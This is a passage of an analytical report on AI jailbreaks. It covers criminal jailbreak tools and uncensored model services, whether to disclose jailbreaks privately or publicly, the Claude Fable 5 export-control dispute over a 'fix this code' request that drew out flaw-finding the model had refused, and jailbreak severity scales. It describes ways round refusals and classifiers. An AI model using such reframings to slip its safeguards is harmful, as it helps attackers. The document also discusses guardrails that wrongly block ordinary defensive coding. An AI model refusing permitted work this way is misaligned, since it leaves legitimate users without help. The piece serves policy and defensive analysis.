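Trim's tutorial also recommended other models for requests that Claude kept refusing, which is what Pliny says attackers do. But the finished tool still used Claude for the most serious flaws, even though GLM-5 could be used without a jailbreak, so Trim apparently thought the closed model was worth the effort. Closed models' lead over open-weight ones gives defenders time to prepare, as AISI also argues, and a jailbreak for one of the best closed models shortens that time.

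*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a service that doesn't seem to involve a jailbreak. The security company Sophos found it advertised in August 2026 for $35 to $75 a month, though the service's own website listed lower prices. The seller promised a model "without moral or ethical restrictions" and claimed to have built it himself. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it is a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer, it wrote one, but they didn't check whether the code worked.

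Sophos considers such a service more stable than one based on a jailbreak, which stops working when the developer blocks it. If sellers agree, even incomplete fixes do some good by making jailbreaks a poor basis for a business, since customers who have paid for a month expect the product to work for a month. Sellers may turn to open-weight models instead, as the seller behind Luciferus seems to have done, but these are weaker than the best closed models.

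Neither report traces its service to a technique that a hobbyist published. Mascellino links Trim's tool to the methods in Trim's own tutorial. Trim may have learned some of them from hobbyists, since much of this knowledge is public, but Mascellino names no earlier source. Trim also claimed that one of the tool's prompts drew on a leaked system prompt for Fable 5. Hobbyists often extract and publish system prompts, and Pliny lists this among his main skills. But Mascellino doesn't say who leaked this one, and Anthropic publishes system prompts itself, so Trim may not have needed a leak. If Sophos is right about Luciferus's model, a hobbyist's jailbreak would have been of no use for that service.

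These two cases therefore can't settle whether hobbyists help criminals, but they do show that criminals teach one another. Another forum member replied to Trim's tutorial with technical details that confirmed his methods. If hobbyists stopped posting, criminals would still teach one another this way, although people who can't find or don't trust such forums would have fewer places to learn.

### Reporting first or posting at once

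In the 2024 interview, Pliny claimed that, to his knowledge, developers had never fully patched any of his jailbreaks. When people told him that a prompt had stopped working, he could get it working again by retrying a few times or changing a couple of words. VentureBeat's own article seems to contradict this, since it mentions that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt. Both statements can be true if OpenAI blocked the prompt as Pliny had written it but not close variations. That would fit FAR.AI's expectation that developers block a jailbreak's wording without addressing the idea behind it.

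If Pliny was right, his claim weakens the case for posting jailbreaks so that developers can fix them. He had been posting them for months, and by his own account the fixes didn't hold, while everyone who read the posts learned how to get past the guardrails. Pliny could reply that he also wants to convince people that guardrails don't work, and that a jailbreak that survives every fix is ideal for this purpose. But that would inform the public without making the models safer.

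Only Pliny has tested the claim, and he made it before Anthropic and OpenAI had the classifiers that FAR.AI failed to beat in 2026. Even then, he found some systems much harder to jailbreak than others, and said the hardest included those with strict filters that wiped the whole conversation. The later results suggest that more developers have since moved toward strict filters.

There are better arguments for posting. One is that a developer can ignore a private report but not an embarrassing post that a million people have seen. Shen and colleagues, for instance, had heard back from only one of the five organisations they contacted. Another is that a private report helps only the company that receives it. A technique that works on ChatGPT may also work on Grok, but xAI can't fix the problem if only OpenAI has been told about it.

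Neither argument requires posting a working prompt on the first day. FAR.AI published how many universal jailbreaks it had found on each model and how cheaply, which embarrasses the companies at the bottom of the ranking. It gave the full transcripts only to the developers concerned. A hobbyist could do something similar by reporting a technique to several developers at once and announcing publicly that it works. If a developer did nothing, she could publish the details later, as security researchers do with software flaws. She would get less fame this way, because people can't try a prompt they haven't seen, and sceptics might doubt that it exists.

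How much it protects people to delay publishing a jailbreak depends on who else knows the technique. Suppose a developer takes ten days to fix a jailbreak after a private report, but only three if the prompt is public. If criminals are already using it, posting it ends the attacks a week sooner. If nobody else has found it, posting it creates three days of risk. The person who finds a jailbreak usually can't tell which is the case.

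The better choice also depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. If it produces only explicit song lyrics, three days of copying will do hardly any damage, and it makes little difference whether she reports it first. But a single copy could do serious harm if the jailbreak turns a leading model into a capable assistant for breaking into hospital computer systems. Private reporting is therefore better for universal jailbreaks of the most capable closed models, unless there are signs that criminals already have the technique or that the developer won't act.

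### Three missing measurements

That advice rests on guesses about how quickly other people find a jailbreak, how quickly they misuse it, and how long a repair lasts. Researchers could measure all three, although much of the necessary data belongs to the developers.

**Independent rediscovery** happens when someone else finds the same jailbreak without having heard of it. Keeping a jailbreak secret gives the developer plenty of time to respond if rediscovery takes a year, but very little if it usually happens within days. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, nobody succeeded in the first five days, and then four entrants did so within two days of one another. This could mean that capable people tend to find the same weaknesses at about the same time, but the four entrants may have found different ones.

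A developer could estimate the rate from the overlap between teams of testers. Suppose one team finds 20 jailbreaks and another finds 10, including 5 that the first team also found. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's jailbreaks. If it has also found a quarter of all the jailbreaks that exist, there are about 40. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about 15 are still unknown. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, because their findings will overlap more than those of independent teams. OpenAI had four private organisations and AISI testing GPT-5.6, so it could probably make this calculation already, though it would first have to decide when two differently worded prompts count as the same jailbreak.

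The time from publication to misuse is harder to establish. Trim took 82 days to get from his tutorial to his product, but he was a criminal building on his own work. In Shen and colleagues' data, a family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, which measures only how fast enthusiasts shared them. Neither figure shows how soon a stranger does harm with a hobbyist's post. A developer could search its stored conversations from before and after a post for the prompt and its close variations, then check what people asked for once the prompt had worked. If the first malicious uses came before the post, those users didn't get the idea from it. This method would miss anyone who took the technique to another company's model.

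Developers also seldom report how long a repair lasts. OpenAI's figure of 0% for its own best attack shows that the repair worked when OpenAI tested it, but not whether it still worked after someone reworded the attack or after the next update. A developer could give each reported jailbreak to testers again after one, three and six months, let them change the wording, and count how many attempts they need. AISI or a university could test Pliny's claim from 2024 in the same way, since his old prompts are public, by checking how many still work after a few retries and a couple of changed words.

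## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and the grading of jailbreaks

Developers should fix serious jailbreaks faster than minor ones, but in June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. That month, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 because of one reported bypass, and the model stayed offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic thought the bypass was minor, and a leading security expert said it wasn't a bypass. In response, Anthropic and later an industry body proposed scales for grading jailbreaks.

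### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave a few partners Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails, for defensive security work.

Shortly afterwards, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had used sophisticated prompting methods involving several AI agents and obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt.

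Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. It said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. According to Anthropic, Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and the classifiers were still working. Anthropic added that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the outputs, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. The claim about authorship is plausible because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so the older model could have written some of the answers in the screenshots. But Anthropic did the checking itself, and outsiders can't repeat it from screenshots.

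This disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Refusal training is a guardrail, so getting past it is a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if a classifier would still have stopped anything worse. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models. By that standard, whatever Pliny got out of Fable 5 itself was probably a minor jailbreak.

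Amazon researchers had written a report on a different method, which they had used to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Friday, 12 June, after learning of the report, the government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its account of the order mentions only Amazon's report, and nothing suggests that Pliny's post played any part.

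Anthropic had privately given the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order hasty and misguided. She and other security experts also signed an open letter asking the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, to lift the controls and have the analysis behind them re-examined. By her account, her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed. The letter therefore shows how much they valued the models for defence, but it isn't evidence about what Amazon found.

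The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique but also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the decision but wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

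### Four descriptions of a bypass

The government, Anthropic, Moussouris and Pliny all commented on the same model's guardrails in the same month, but Pliny was describing his own attack, while the other three were describing Amazon's.

| Who | Which attack | What it got past | How serious it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Amazon's | Safeguards that mattered to national security | Serious enough for export controls |
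| Anthropic | Amazon's | The outer part of a deliberately wide safety margin | Minor, since it unlocked only routine defensive work |
| Moussouris | Amazon's | Nothing, because the requests were defensive | Not a danger, and a reason to keep the model available |
| Pliny | Pliny's | The model's restrictive safety layer | A "liberation" covering several dangerous subjects |

The government's reasoning is the hardest to reconstruct. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when the government approved Fable 5's return, Lutnick posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model and to strengthen American leadership in AI. It is unclear from his post whether officials had come to see the bypass as harmless or thought the new classifier had dealt with a real danger.

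Anthropic and Moussouris opposed the restriction for different reasons. Anthropic accepted that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail but argued that this gave them access to little. Moussouris thought the guardrail should not have been there at all. A better classifier could therefore be a remedy in Anthropic's view, but in hers it would only block defenders more reliably.

Anthropic says the model produced the code that demonstrated an exploit, while Moussouris says the researchers turned the models' output into test scripts manually, in several steps. Both may be describing the same scripts, but the difference matters because a model that writes an attack unaided is more useful to a criminal than one whose output an expert has to assemble.

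### When "fix this code" is a bypass

Moussouris gives the fullest public description of what the researchers did. They took open-source code with flaws already listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. Then they asked the models to "fix this code", and used the results to make scripts that tested the repairs.

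Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-letter customer name but never checks the name's length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, which may crash the program or, at worst, let an attacker take control of it. A model that repairs the program has to find this mistake, and the line it adds shows a reader where the mistake was. The programmer then needs a test that enters an overlong name and confirms that the program now rejects it. The same test crashes the old version, so it is also a simple demonstration of the flaw.

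There is a good case for calling the request a bypass, because Fable 5 wouldn't look for security flaws when the researchers asked it to, but found them when they asked for something that required finding them. An attacker could paste in somebody else's code, ask for a repair and keep the list of changes. That list would be a security patch, and Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from one.

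Moussouris has a good case too. The request contains no role-play, code words or false claim about who is asking. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and she considers helping with this work the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. A model that wasn't allowed to identify flaws would be worse at repairing any program, because it has to find a flaw before it can fix it.

These views are compatible. The prompt got past a guardrail, because Fable 5 did what it had just declined to do. That doesn't mean the result was dangerous, and the prompt's wording doesn't show whether it was.

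Such work is hard for a classifier to sort into the classes Anthropic published in July. A programmer who finds a flaw, fixes it and writes a test that triggers it can move through low-risk dual use, benign use and high-risk dual use in a few minutes. Anthropic described the whole Amazon episode as routine defensive work, even though one output demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic presumably distinguishes a script that tests a patch from a tool for breaking into a live system, but a classifier has to do so without information about where the user will run the code.

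Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, however, wrote in AI Frontiers in August that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. The outcome partly supports both views. Anthropic says the new classifier stops these prompts nearly every time, but CyberScoop expected the additional false positives to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

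### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main argument that the bypass was minor relies on a test in which it gave other models the same task. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the flaws Fable 5 had identified. It also asked eight models, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, to produce the single exploit demonstration, and all eight could. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

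Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, since its newest product was offline and the result was an argument for bringing it back. It named the models, and the government and Amazon had the report, so they could have caught an outright falsehood. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model got, or whether the testers pointed it to the right part of the code. A model "could" identify a flaw even if it found it only once in fifty tries, after a hint.

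Moussouris's description of the test material makes the result easier to believe. The catalogued flaws may have been described in the models' training data, and researchers who plant flaws for an experiment don't necessarily make them hard to find. The most capable model in the world is probably not the only one that could spot them.

If Amazon used easy flaws, Anthropic's comparison shows that Fable 5's answers were nothing special, but not what the technique would have produced on harder code. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. To find out, someone would have to give Fable 5 code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, ask it to fix the code, and see whether the classifier intervened. Anthropic may have done this, since it says categorically that the technique exposed no such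 abilities, but it published no such test.

Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the comparison with weaker models, though independent checks cover other parts of the dispute. Moussouris read the paper, which she got from Anthropic, and agreed that the fuss was unwarranted, but she doesn't report rerunning the experiment. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the guardrails from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose head had ordered the controls. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July, but FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks and tested the model after its return.

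The new classifier is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own result. Requests to Fable 5 that it blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If the technique unlocked nothing more, the classifier inconveniences programmers and prevents hardly any harm. The classifier is useful if the technique could have unlocked more on harder code, but then the comparison with weaker models didn't establish how dangerous the technique was. Anthropic may have accepted a poor trade-off to get the model back.

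Part of Moussouris's case was that export controls on Fable and Mythos achieve little if other models can do the same work. US controls don't reach foreign and open-weight systems, and she expected many of them to match the two models within months. She also drew on her experience with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 it added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks, and she spent years in the US expert group that eventually won exemptions for them. Her experience is a fair warning about broad wording, but it applies less well to a model that is far ahead of the alternatives, because a delay of some months could give defenders time to make repairs.

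### Anthropic's draft scale

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it pointed out that there was no agreed standard for which jailbreaks developers should fix first or when governments should step in. It proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a draft in July. The draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

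A jailbreak gets points on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
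- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets none.

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in prompting. A jailbreak could be very easy to use but help only beginners, or it could take a skilled prompter hours but produce something that impresses a professional hacker. The score for capability gain falls if most of the output is wrong and only an expert can pick out what works, because the attacker still has to supply the judgment.

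Scoring starts with capability gain. If that is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or famous it is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, then may raise that level but never lower it. For example, the assessor might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique revealed a critical flaw in very widely used software, or if the developer had no way of stopping the technique soon.

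Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe, because the attacker would have gained a way into countless systems that nobody knew how to defend. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects it. SecurityBrief UK describes this shifting baseline of what other tools can find as central to judging whether a jailbreak creates any new risk.

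Other scales measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that depends on how many companies' models a technique works on (25% of the score), how many models (15%), how many subjects (30%) and how faithfully the model answers (30%). In 0DIN's worked example, a technique that affects three of five companies (1.5 points), seven of ten models (1.05) and two of three subjects (2), with answers that are 80% faithful (2.4), scores 6.95.

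This formula has no term for what the attacker gains. It is useful for measuring how widespread a weakness is, so a trick that made every chatbot swear could score very well, though it would score zero on Anthropic's scale. Each additional model that gives the same answer raises 0DIN's score but may lower the capability gain on Anthropic's scale.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and accept comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

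The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | The model attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works unchanged for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
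| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer it throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The assessor combines severity and likelihood into a final rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware remarked on how closely the scheme resembles Anthropic's draft, though it had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the scheme.

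Anthropic's draft requires a capability gain above zero, then adds it to three other scores. In the Forum's version, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds little capability can't get a high rating just because it is famous and easy to use. This is an improvement, because a simple sum could rank a public trick with a small benefit above a secret technique that turns a leading model into an expert attacker.

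For the top capability gain score, Anthropic also compares the output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares it with what the same model could do without safeguards. The Forum's comparison is easier for developers to measure, because they can run the model with and without safeguards. Outsiders usually can't, so they have trouble showing that a jailbreak deserves a 3.

Anthropic and the Forum may also treat secrecy differently. Anthropic gives no points for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential. As Tom's Hardware describes it, the Forum's score depends on how hard the technique is to find, which confidentiality doesn't change. The Forum's approach seems safer, because someone else may find an easy technique independently.

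The Forum also warns that a jailbreak with a capability gain of zero can still be harmful. In that case, the developer has a reason to handle the problem through its ordinary policies and security ratings instead. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy that service, so the jailbreak adds no capability, but the developer may still want to ban the user.

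### Scoring the Amazon finding

The public facts are enough to score the Amazon finding roughly under the Forum's framework. The scores here are estimates, and neither the Forum nor Anthropic has published any for this case.

| Score | Estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, if Anthropic's comparison holds | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration |
| Capability scope | 1 or 2 | It worked on several pieces of code, but finding a flaw and demonstrating it are closely related tasks |
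| Ease of deployment | 1 | The request is trivial, but making the scripts took several manual steps |
| Ease of discovery | 2 or 3 | Programmers type such requests every day, and Moussouris's post made the wording public |

Because the capability gain is zero, the other three scores hardly matter, and the finding belongs at the bottom of the scale. It would also be CJS-0 under Anthropic's draft. If the technique also worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, the capability gain might be 2 or 3. Its ease of discovery would then be alarming, because everybody would already know how to use it.

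The framework therefore wouldn't have ended the dispute in June by itself, because nearly everything depends on one number, and the only public evidence for it comes from Anthropic. But officials could have used the framework to work out what to ask for. CAISI could have given Fable 5 and the best freely available model the phrase "fix this code" with a few dozen programs containing flaws of increasing difficulty, and compared the results within days. Instead, the controls lasted 18 days and ended without the government publicly explaining how dangerous it thought the technique was.

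Pliny's claim is harder to score because neither scale covers chemistry, explosives or psychological manipulation. That leaves only the cybersecurity outputs, which also score zero if Anthropic is right that they contained nothing beyond public information. Pliny had presented the screenshots as proof that the guardrails failed. They may well prove that refusal training failed, but a severity scale doesn't measure that.

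### Grading effects instead of people

Neither scale accounts for why someone wanted the jailbreak. Leaving motive out makes sense when deciding how fast to fix a jailbreak, because a prompt found by a bored student works equally well for an extortionist. It also means assessors don't have to guess at motives, for which there is very little evidence. The developer still needs another way to decide whether to thank the person who found the jailbreak or close their account.

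The conduct of the person who finds a jailbreak does indirectly affect its severity rating in Anthropic's draft. Suppose two people find the same technique, and one reports it privately while the other posts it on X. The posted version gets the maximum score for discoverability and the reported one gets zero, so posting alone can raise the severity rating. Hobbyists who care about safety could take this as a measure of the harm an early post does.

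The moving baseline is the best feature of both scales and the easiest to abuse. It stops a developer or a government from treating old knowledge as dangerous just because a new model can repeat it. But the baseline depends on what counts as already available. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal cybersecurity jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $24. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, weak guardrails at xAI lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at every other company. Two developers whose models share a weakness could each cite the other's model to score their own jailbreak at zero. The scales would avoid this if they compared a jailbreak only with what other models can do without being jailbroken.

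Grading jailbreaks one at a time can also miss a large cumulative change. Suppose a new open-weight model raises the baseline every six months, and each new jailbreak of a closed model takes attackers slightly beyond it. Each jailbreak would get a low grade, even though after three years attackers could do far more than at the start. Severity scores help a developer decide what to repair this week, but they don't measure the accumulated danger.

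The companies that helped write these scales have a stake in the results. Anthropic drafted its version while its own model was under dispute. Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, was one of the partners and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Developers do know their models best, and a standard they had no part in might be impractical. The rule that an assessor can raise a CJS level but not lower it offers some protection, but the crucial judgment, whether capability gain is zero, comes before the rule applies. It would be better if an institute such as CAISI or AISI, with access to the model without its guardrails, assigned that score and published how it made the comparison.

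Software security has rated flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) since 2005. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC, for lessons on scoring jailbreaks. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the near future, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Both were needed because a severity score alone does neither. The jailbreak scales include likelihood from the start, but they estimate it from how easy a technique is to find and use, without data on whether criminals are using it.

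Both scales cover only cybersecurity, where capability gain is unusually easy to test. An assessor can give two models the same program and count the flaws each one finds. For biological weapons, a fair comparison might require laboratory work that nobody should do, so the assessor would have to rely on experts' opinions of a written answer. Capability gain barely makes sense as a measure for erotica or insults, because the user wants the text itself and gains no ability to attack anyone.

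The scales also do not account for how much access a model has. According to Kumari, Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or automated actions. A jailbroken customer service bot that can open every customer's file may cause serious harm even with no hacking skill. Its capability gain would be zero, and the company would have to treat the problem as an ordinary security failure.

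A score of zero can also suggest that a guardrail is too broad. If a jailbreak unlocks only what any scanner or weaker model provides, the guardrail was restricting honest users for little benefit, because attackers could already get the same thing. Developers could use these scores to decide which rules to relax. After the Amazon report, Anthropic judged the bypass minor but then blocked more. It had a government to satisfy, but if developers use the scale only to decide what to repair, guardrails will block more each time somebody finds a harmless way past them.
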